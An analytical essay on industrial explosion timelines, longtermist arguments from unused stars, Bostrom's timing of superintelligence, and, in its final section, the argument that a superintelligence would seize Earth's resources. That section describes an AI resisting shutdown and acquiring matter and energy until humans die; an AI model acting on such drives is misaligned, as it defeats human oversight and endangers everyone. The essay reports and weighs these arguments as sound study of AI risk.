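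Binder's 402 industries are also on Earth, where they have water, an atmosphere to carry away their heat, and existing roads, ports and power stations. A factory on Mercury would have none of these, so the claim that growth needs no new technology doesn't apply there. Somebody would first have to design an industry that makes all its own parts from Mercury's rock, and nobody has an estimate for that based on data as good as Binder's.

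### Forty-eight doublings

If somebody did design it, the remaining time would depend mostly on how quickly it doubled. Suppose the builders start with 10⁹ kilograms of machines, or a million tonnes. That is about the weight of twenty million robots of 50 kilograms each. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. The number of doublings it would take to turn the whole planet into machines is

n = log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁹) ≈ 48

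The starting mass makes little difference, because landing a thousand tonnes instead of a million adds only ten doublings. Building the lightweight swarm of iron film, which needs about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, requires ten fewer doublings.

The table shows how long this growth would take at different rates. One is 15 per cent a year, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives as the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use.

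| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Film swarm (38 doublings) | All of Mercury (48 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | An economy growing at 3 per cent a year | 890 years | 1,100 years |
| 4.6 years | AI's recent electricity use | 180 years | 220 years |
| 1 year | Autonomous factories with current technology | 38 years | 48 years |
| 1 month | A middle case, for illustration | 3 years | 4 years |
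| 1 week | The fastest case under discussion | 9 months | 11 months |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan falls between the yearly and monthly rows. Its collecting area grows 670-fold every five years, doubling about every six and a half months.

Heat would make the fastest entries in the last column unachievable. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury would shed heat too slowly for machines to dismantle it in less than about 840 years. An industry that doubled every year would reach this limit after about 39 doublings, with over 99 per cent of the planet still in place. At one doubling a week, even the film swarm would take about a year and a half instead of nine months.

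Doubling times might also shrink as the machines improved. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took nine tenths as long as the one before, all 48 would take just under ten years. But the last would take less than three days, and there must be some minimum time for copying a machine that limits how short a doubling can get.

One such minimum is the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days, even if growth requires nothing but energy for making panels. Binder then looked for the fastest-growing solar power system that an economy with plenty of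 robot labour could plausibly build on Earth, allowing for decades of engineering advances. Denain and Ho report that such a system could double in a matter of weeks. Sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury as at Earth, which would shorten the payback time if machines there could make panels for the same energy. Binder's calculation covers only the power supply, so it supports a doubling time of weeks as a possible limit but does not show whether a complete industry could get near it.

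### Experiments, repairs and the last 1 per cent

The calculations so far assume that the technology has already been invented. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates how long that would take. It argues that another 500 years of human progress would surely give us nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, so superhuman AI working a hundred times as fast could develop them in "five years or so". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a slower version, in which a century of technological progress takes a decade.

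A hundredfold speed-up in thinking becomes a hundredfold speed-up in progress only if everything else speeds up too. Metal takes time to fatigue and crystals take time to grow, and a prototype has to run for a year to show that it lasts a year. If a share s of those 500 years consists of waiting for the physical world, and AI speeds up only the rest, the total is

T = 500 × (s + (1 − s) / 100) years

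With s at 1 per cent, the work takes ten years. With s at 10 per cent, it takes 54.

AI systems could reduce the waiting by running many experiments at once, simulating some of them and choosing the rest more carefully. But some prototypes have to be built one after another, because each depends on what went wrong with the last. Nobody knows what s would be for a self-copying factory on Mercury, and its value matters more to Cotra's forecast than whether the AI thinks a hundred or a thousand times as fast as humans.

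Only some delays have this effect. A delay in learning how to build the first working mine holds up all the others. But if each mine takes three years to build, the economy can still double every year, as long as the builders start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. The construction time ties up machines and labour, but growth can continue through it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, raises more practical problems in his debate with Cotra. They disagree about how soon to expect what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) called this plausible within five to ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says it is more likely than not within ten years.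 Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens in the first 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee wrote that delivery robots he had seen on a university campus were about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company that made them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons were poor reliability, repairs and thin profits. He argues that humanoid robots face the same problems and also have poor hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not economic, however intelligent the AI controlling it. Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were, so better AI would make existing hardware much more useful.

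Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as climbing a telephone pole or fixing a machine at a mine in Chile. Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By then, he thinks, engineers would probably have automated the last task too.

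That is a good reply for an economy on Earth. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, and there would be no freed workers on Mercury. People on Earth could not easily operate the machines there by remote control either, since a signal takes between four and twelve minutes to arrive. Lee's last 1 per cent is therefore a much bigger obstacle to dismantling planets than to filling the Earth with robots.

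Some of the knowledge AI systems would need is not written down anywhere. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings keep each machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more general systems could work it out by trial and error. Both replies are reasonable, though trial and error would again take time in the physical world.

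Useful inventions usually take a long time to spread, which is a broader reason to expect delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will also spread slowly, which they call "AI as normal technology". Binder says that slow diffusion could delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Regulation would also cause delay, but he expects some country to allow the robots because they would make it vastly richer. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error. That may be fair when estimating the date of the explosion. But Cotra's claim is about the time between automated research and the new technologies, and a delay of a few years would be longer than the whole period she allows.

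Lee is less sceptical about growth than you might think from his median. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good working prototype to between a hundred million and a billion robots. Even starting from ten thousand robots, reaching a hundred million takes 13 doublings, or one every nine to eighteen months. That is fairly close to Binder's rate, although Lee's robots would have a human economy to help build them. His median is 50 years largely because he is unsure when a good enough robot will exist.

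### When growth outgrows the Earth

Growth at such rates would soon run into physical limits. Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, calculated when the world's energy use would reach several of them. For a limit on power, the time is

t = k / r

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. Because k is a logarithm, an enormous resource lasts only a little longer than a large one.

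| Limit | k | Growth of 1 per cent a year | Growth of 15 per cent a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that strikes the Earth | 9.1 | 910 years | 61 years | 13 years |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to 100 °C | 10.0 | 1,000 years | 67 years | 14 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,100 years | 200 years | 44 years |

The last column applies their method to Binder's doubling time. The column before it applies the recent growth of AI's electricity use to all the world's energy from the start. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from AI's actual share adds about 40 years to each figure in that column. Extending five years of growth over two centuries is also a bold step. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that might slow that growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage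 of training data.

After seven doublings, long before the Earth boiled, waste heat from fusion or fission would add about 2 per cent to the heat the planet absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm it by roughly one and a half degrees. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but growth would exhaust the available sunlight after 13 doublings. An industrial explosion on Earth would therefore have to end or move into space within about 15 years. Nachtrieb and Smith regard collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step and mention companies' plans for orbital data centres.

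Others see the same limits as a reason to expect growth to end. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, notes that exponential growth is common in nature but tends not to last, since the growth of both children and populations levels off. The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to loosen the limits at first by making much better use of resources, but says faster growth could soon use up the gain. Pueyo also argues that firms competing without much regulation would keep growing whether or not this benefited people.

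Vinding is right that the growth must stop eventually, but this doesn't settle whether it would stop before or after a Dyson swarm is built. The Sun's total output is one of the limits. The growth would reach the limits on Earth much sooner, but they would stop it only if industry couldn't leave the planet. Denain and Ho want people to study the engineering question of whether it can.

### What recent AI progress can settle

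Progress on the first half of the argument has been very fast. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that this length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. It has doubled more than ten times in about four years. Days after Clark wrote this, METR published an estimate of 16 hours or more for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current tasks can't give reliable figures beyond 16 hours.

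AI companies already use their systems to build the next ones. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that OpenAI hoped to have AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. In September OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, though people still set the research priorities. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some experts who take such developments as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way and others who see AI as one more software tool.

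None of these figures measures how long it takes to build a mine or how often a robot's elbow fails. An AI system could do a month of programming by itself and still lack the knowledge to refine Mercury's rock. The nearest evidence on physical research is a test Clark describes in a later issue of the newsletter, in which only a couple of the most powerful models could deal with unexpected faults in their equipment. Clark takes the strongest models' success as a sign of advances to come, but most models still failed at something laboratories face all the time.

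Cotra and Lee would both instead watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots perform. Lee pays special attention to cost and ease of repair, and Cotra to the hands. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route to self-sufficiency. If cheap, reliable humanoids spread rapidly, even with clumsy hands, Lee would take it as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would also like somebody to work out and track how many people, from miners to power-station crews, it takes to keep today's AI systems running. She guesses tens of millions.

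## The longtermist argument from unused stars

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could run an economy without us. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that potential lives are lost with every year of waiting, because suns are already "illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people, but it can't recover energy that a star has already radiated away.

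The argument has four premises: usable energy is going to waste now, future technology could use it to support more lives, those lives would be worth living, and a good life counts as much no matter how late it comes or how many other people already have good lives.

Physics supports the claim about energy, and Dyson, Armstrong and Sandberg made the case for the technology. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that the lives would be good, because most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably arrange tolerable conditions. The premise about how lives count is the most open to dispute. Utilitarians accept it, and Bostrom points out that people who value friendship, character or beauty can reach the same conclusion if a large enough part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows. The conclusion holds even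 with some discounting of the future.

To estimate the loss, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed it has 10¹³ stars. Each star could power computers doing 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating one person takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at once, so a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. With only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second. For the Sun alone, the same inputs give a loss of about three biological lives a second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ simulated ones.

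Bostrom took the figure of 10⁴² from Bradbury's unreviewed manuscript on Matrioshka brains, but said it relied on technologies for which others had made a strong case. The weak source matters little here, because Landauer's limit at room temperature allows a figure about a hundred thousand times higher.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, because a civilisation that destroys itself never reaches the stars. Accelerationists put speed first, and the argument seems to make faster technology the top priority if the risk of self-destruction is ignored.

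Suppose the stars stay useful for L years. A delay of D years then wastes a fraction D/L of the total. Raising the chance of ever reaching them by Δ gains a fraction of at least Δ. The two balance when

D = Δ × L

If the usable future lasts a billion years (L), reducing existential risk by one percentage point (Δ) is worth a delay of ten million years (D). Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so even a very small reduction in risk is worth more than avoiding the delay. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

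This equation does not include the number of lives per star, so someone who thinks simulated people are impossible, or who cuts every population estimate by a factor of a trillion, gets the same ten million years. The comparison between safety and speed depends only on how long the opportunity lasts, but it assumes that delay makes humanity safer. Delay gains nothing if it leaves the danger unchanged or exposes humanity to other dangers.

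Later writers took up the paper's conclusion more than the idea in its title. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but longtermists usually use it for the loss if humanity never expands, or expands badly.

### Counting the lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the total number of future lives at stake, rather than the rate of loss. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives. For the whole accessible universe, he estimated at least 10³⁴ years of biological life, or 10³² lives. Including simulated people raised the figure to 10⁵² lives.

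*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) gave a larger estimate. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the number of stars available depends on how fast probes can travel. Bostrom put the number at about 6 × 10¹⁸ if probes travel at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ if they travel at 99 per cent of it. If a tenth of the stars have a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years, the total is around 10³⁵ lives. Building rotating habitats in space instead of using planets raises the total to perhaps 10⁴³.

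To estimate how many simulated people there could be, Nick Bostrom imagined every star surrounded by a Dyson sphere, with computers running close to Landauer's limit. The computers around each star would perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second, for a total of 10⁸⁵ over the lifetimes of all the stars. Simulating one mind for a century takes about 10²⁷ operations, so this would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives of that length.

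Newberry (2021) objected in *How many lives does the future hold?* that these figures describe how many people could live, whereas decisions should be based on how many we should expect to live. His working draft for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives separate estimates for humanity staying on Earth, settling the solar system and spreading beyond it.

| | Biological lives | Simulated lives |
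|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Newberry, solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Bostrom 2013, accessible universe | 10³² | 10⁵² |
| Bostrom 2014, accessible universe | 10³⁵ to 10⁴³ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Newberry, accessible universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

Bostrom's estimate of the number of simulated lives grew a millionfold in a year. Even for the Sun alone, the number of simulated people who could live at once depends heavily on the assumptions. Newberry assumes that they get 1 per cent of the Sun's power and that each uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, which gives 10²³ people. Bostrom's assumptions from 2003 imply 10²⁵, and those from 2014 imply 10²⁹. Nobody knows how much computing a simulated person needs, because none has been built.

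No one knows whether a simulated person would feel anything, and if not, the lives counted in the right-hand column are worth nothing. Pablo (2022), in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the cosmic endowment, cautions that "humans" is only a convenient unit and implies nothing about which beings matter morally. One reader of an online copy of Bostrom's passage doubted that the unit works at all, because digital minds might be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger feelings than ours. A count of human lifetimes could then tell us very little about how good their world would be.

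### Three numbers multiplied together

The expected number of lives that an action adds is

N × c × Δ

where N is the number of lives in some possible future, c is your credence in that future (how likely you think it is, provided that humanity survives), and Δ is how much the action reduces existential risk.

In 2013 Bostrom started with an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, gave it a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considered the value of reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He concluded that this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, in a sentence that political critics of longtermism often quote. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he claimed. The conclusion is the same despite such a large error, which is a good reason to examine the inputs one at a time.

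The table below uses a Δ of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) throughout, and lower credences for the more extravagant futures. The credences are illustrative.

| Future | N | c | Expected lives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| People settle the solar system | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 10¹¹ |
| Simulated people around the Sun | 10³⁰ | 1 in a million | 10¹² |
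| People settle the accessible universe | 10³⁵ | 1 in a million | 10¹⁷ |
| Simulated people throughout the accessible universe | 10⁵⁸ | 1 in a trillion | 10³⁴ |

The last row is meant to be the least credible, yet it contributes almost all of the total. You would need to give it a credence of one in 10⁴⁵ to reduce its contribution to the ten lives in the first row. Changing Δ multiplies every row by the same factor, so the result depends on N, and mostly on the assumptions that minds can run on computers and that they spread far beyond the Sun. Evidence can lower a careful person's credence from one in ten to one in a thousand, but I don't think anyone could say what evidence would lower it from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁵.

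Newberry calculates the expected number of lives using the assumptions of an extremely sceptical reader, who sees no chance of reaching other stars and a one in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system, and who expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital people. His draft gives 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying the inputs gives about 10²³. He warns in the draft that it probably contains errors. Even the lower figure is a billion times larger than the Earth-only estimate.

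### Strong longtermism on one planet

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the fullest case for acting on such sums in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They argue that people ought to choose such options, and that this holds even under most moral theories that allow for other duties, when the stakes are this high and the choice violates nobody's rights.

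Their argument has two parts. The expected number of future people is enormous, and some actions available now predictably affect how well the future goes. One example is AI safety. They suppose a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next century, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. That makes the Δ for a billion dollars one in 100,000, and for a hundred dollars one in a trillion. The results depend on how many future people they assume:

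| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 |

Saving a life by handing out malaria nets costs several thousand dollars, so $100 saves a few hundredths of a life. The restricted estimate matches Newberry's figure for people who never leave the Earth, and under it spending on AI safety is still several thousand times as effective. Greaves and MacAskill's argument therefore does not strictly depend on Dyson swarms, other galaxies or simulated minds.

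The argument does depend on Δ, the guess about what a billion dollars buys, which is the input people know least about. If that guess is ten thousand times too optimistic, $100 saves only a hundredth of a life on the restricted estimate, less than the same money spent on malaria nets would save. On the low estimate, $100 would still save a hundred lives. With the cosmic numbers, the case therefore holds even if the guess about Δ is very bad.

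### Whether anyone loses a life that never begins

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so leaving star systems empty wrongs no one. Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known form in 1973, when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Many people who have never read population ethics would agree with him. Anyone who does can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still hold that we owe nothing to people who would never be born.

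The usual reply comes from Derek Parfit. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist, an effect Bostrom also notes in a footnote. If an act is wrong only if it is worse for a particular person, a government could poison the soil for the year 2300 and wrong nobody, since the people living then would not otherwise have been born. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept and weaken the view, for instance by comparing how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Greaves and MacAskill build on such weaker views. A superintelligence might fix a society's values for millions of years, and a population that will exist in any case would gain a great deal from good values.

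That reply preserves a reason to care about the far future, but it gives up the claim that we owe it to possible people to create them. It can also make the size of the endowment a reason for worry. Many people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones, and if 10⁵⁸ simulated lives were unpleasant, creating them would be worse than anything that has happened so far.

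### Very small chances

Even someone who wants to create happy people may balk at a calculation whose result comes almost entirely from its least likely outcome. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that for any certain benefit, however great, and any probability, however small, some prize is big enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the certain benefit.

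Hayden Wilkinson accepted the label in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He opens with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager, after Freeman Dyson, who also studied whether life could continue forever in a cooling universe. You can either give money to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that might be common in the very distant future. The research has a tiny chance of letting blissful minds exist forever.

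Wilkinson's main argument uses a series of trades in which you accept a slightly lower chance of a vastly bigger prize, say 99.9 per cent of your present chance for a million times as many lives. If you always accept, your chance is down to 10⁻²⁰ after about 46,000 trades. To stop before then, you have to refuse one of the trades, which means that lowering your chance by a tenth of a per cent outweighs any increase in the prize. Alternatively, you can say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, in which case your preferences no longer form a ranking. He also argues that opponents of fanaticism can end up making choices that depend on facts nobody can affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

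I find the argument uncomfortable and haven't seen an easy way to reject it. Some philosophers ignore probabilities below a threshold, or cap how much value any outcome can have. Both approaches have problems, but so does accepting the argument and giving everything to positronium research.

Many longtermists answer that they don't need fanaticism. If a billion dollars reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, that reduction is no smaller than the risks people wear seat belts to guard against. This answer works well for a government deciding whether to fund AI safety, but it doesn't help with the last row of the table, where the credence is tiny even before it is multiplied by Δ.

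### Danger that persists and influence that fades

Everything so far assumes that a civilisation which survives this century will probably go on to enjoy its millions of centuries. David Thorstad questioned that in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Let each century have value v and each carry the same risk r of ending civilisation. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) / r

With r at 20 per cent, that is four centuries' worth. Now suppose people reduce the risk for this century alone by a fraction f. The expected gain is

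f × v

and r has cancelled out. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the world is dangerous or fairly safe. That is well worth having, but it isn't astronomical. People who think that existential risk is very high, as many longtermists do, therefore can't simply add that preventing it has astronomical value, because civilisation would probably fail soon afterwards anyway.

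Longtermists reply that we live in a "time of perils" that will end. They argue that new technologies are dangerous now, but that a wiser or more widely scattered civilisation would be much safer. For civilisation to last the 25 million centuries that Newberry expects of a settled solar system, its risk of ending would have to fall to about one in 25 million per century or less. Thorstad doubts that anybody has good grounds for expecting this. Settling other planets protects against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could follow us there. Optimists think a friendly superintelligence would keep the risk low permanently.

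Longtermists don't need to be confident that risk will fall, though. Someone might think there is a 1 per cent chance that risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, and otherwise expect it to stay at 20 per cent. That 1 per cent chance adds about 10,000 centuries to the expected future of a civilisation that survives the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 200 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Thorstad's objection loses most of its force, but only because nearly all the value again comes from an unlikely scenario.

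Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines a related weakness, which is that our influence on civilisation may not last even if civilisation does. Suppose that we prevent a catastrophe, but each year there is some chance λ of an event that makes our effort irrelevant, such as a later catastrophe that would have happened regardless. If the population stays constant, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/λ. If humanity spreads outwards at a steady speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and the expected benefit is proportional to 1/λ⁴.

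Reducing λ from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand makes the benefit ten times larger on a single planet, but ten thousand times larger for a civilisation that keeps expanding. Fading influence therefore weakens the longtermist argument most if civilisation stays on Earth, and expansion to the stars largely makes up for it. Tarsney found that longtermism holds up well if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

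### Effects nobody can foresee

Thorstad and Tarsney both grant that we know which actions help. James Lenman had argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about the consequences of what we do, since nearly all of them lie in the distant future. Greaves replied in 2016 that we can ignore some of these unknown consequences. Helping somebody across the road will change who is born centuries from now, but we have no reason to expect this to do more good than harm. That reasoning does not apply when we have real reasons to expect good and real reasons to expect harm but no way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness.

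Nobody can add up the effects of a campaign to pause AI development, for example, with any confidence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways such a campaign could backfire. It might drive the work into secret military programmes or intensify international competition. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could set off a more sudden and dangerous advance. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to whoever gave them. He also mentions benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign fails.

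This goes deeper than doubts about the size of Δ, because we may not know whether Δ is positive or negative. A huge N then makes the possible harm as large as the possible benefit. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a longtermist who cannot find a reliable action can pay for research into finding one, or save the money for people who know more. They also think the problem affects everyone. Malaria nets change the size and wealth of future populations too, and anyone who calls them a safe choice is choosing to ignore those effects. I think that is right, but it is a reason to be less sure about charity in general, and it doesn't show which AI policy would make people more likely to reach the stars.

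### Superintelligence for people now alive

In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In his 2026 paper, he sets that perspective aside and considers when superintelligence should arrive if we count only people who already exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized his answer as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite some chance that it kills the species, if it can improve human health.

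Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon if nothing changes. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

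(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting might make the technology safer, but each year about one person in forty dies before it arrives. If safety research reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate r, Bostrom's equations say to launch once the risk has fallen to

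(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the danger they should finally accept.

The table gives the results for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The last column is my own variation, which counts only the far future and leaves out the deaths of existing people. In this variation, a year's delay wastes a billionth of what is at stake, as in the 2003 argument.

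| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch, existing people | Wait, existing people | Wait, far future only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 1,500 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 330 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 170 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years | 83 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 28 years |

The last column assumes that safety research never stalls and that nothing else threatens humanity meanwhile. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction that superintelligence would remove, the 170 years would fall to 38. The gap between the two moral views would still be wide, and better forecasts of AI progress would not close it.

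In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about later years usually lengthens the wait, while a better quality of life afterwards shortens it, as does giving priority to the old, sick and poor. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly towards it and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

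In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nonetheless treats it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised more specific objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. According to another reader, Jan Kulveit objected that the model counts years of healthy life but leaves out what people want, such as for their children to outlive them. Others pointed out that superintelligence might leave most people in permanent servitude, which the model doesn't consider, or that ordinary medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom largely agrees about medicine, saying that a foreseeable cure for ageing would justify a much longer wait.

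Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore does not distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 people in every hundred so that the other three can live for centuries. Few people would choose the second option, and fewer would think they had the right to choose it for others.

In the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more complicated view. He had already said in his 2003 paper that anyone who mainly cares about existing people should give more weight to speed, so he has not contradicted himself. He now develops that half of the argument rather than the impersonal half. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse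 the impersonal half too but set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

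## The extinction argument: why a machine would use our atoms

In Bostrom's 2026 model, readers supply their own value for x, the probability that launching a superintelligence kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks x is close to one if people use anything like today's methods. His argument requires only that the machine have some use for the Earth and no reason to spare the people on it, not that it be malicious.

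The best-known example, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories, then growing portions of space. Bostrom meant the example to illustrate what could happen if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals.

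The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would cause similar trouble. In a 2008 talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. He called such tendencies drives.

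In a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) stated the conclusion in a sentence people still quote: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The combined argument runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that is far better than they are at working out how to achieve goals, and that acts on its own plans.
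2. Being intelligent won't give it humane goals, and its builders won't reliably manage to give it any.
3. For most of the goals it might have, more matter and energy would help, and it would never have enough.
4. The Earth is a source of both, and the people on it might get in the way.
5. The machine will be able to take the Earth at little cost to itself.
6. So it will take the Earth, and everyone will die, unless its goals make sparing people worth the cost.

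The first half of the second premise is the orthogonality thesis from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. This tells us only which machines are possible, so the second half of the premise, that builders will fail to produce a humane machine, needs separate support.

The argument behind Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is about the planet, its sunlight, and the narrow range of conditions in which people can live. Taken literally, the remark is weak, because all living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and no machine would need their atoms in particular.

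### Which goals never have enough

The third premise is one part of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists resources among the means that would help with a wide range of goals, along with survival, self-improvement, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, claims only that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more resources usually allows a better result.

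How much more a machine could use depends on the goal.

| Final goal | Does more matter keep helping? |
|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes, without limit |
| Keep one small region of space in a chosen state | Yes, but less and less |
| Prove the Riemann Hypothesis | Yes, until the machine finds a proof |
| Make exactly 32 paperclips | Hardly, except for checking the result |
| Fetch coffee within ten minutes | No, there is no time to use it |
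| Use as few resources as possible | No |

The mathematical goal is an old example. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the idea that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. In LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, such a machine converts all available mass to computronium. The last goal in the table comes from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which lists it as an exception to the thesis.

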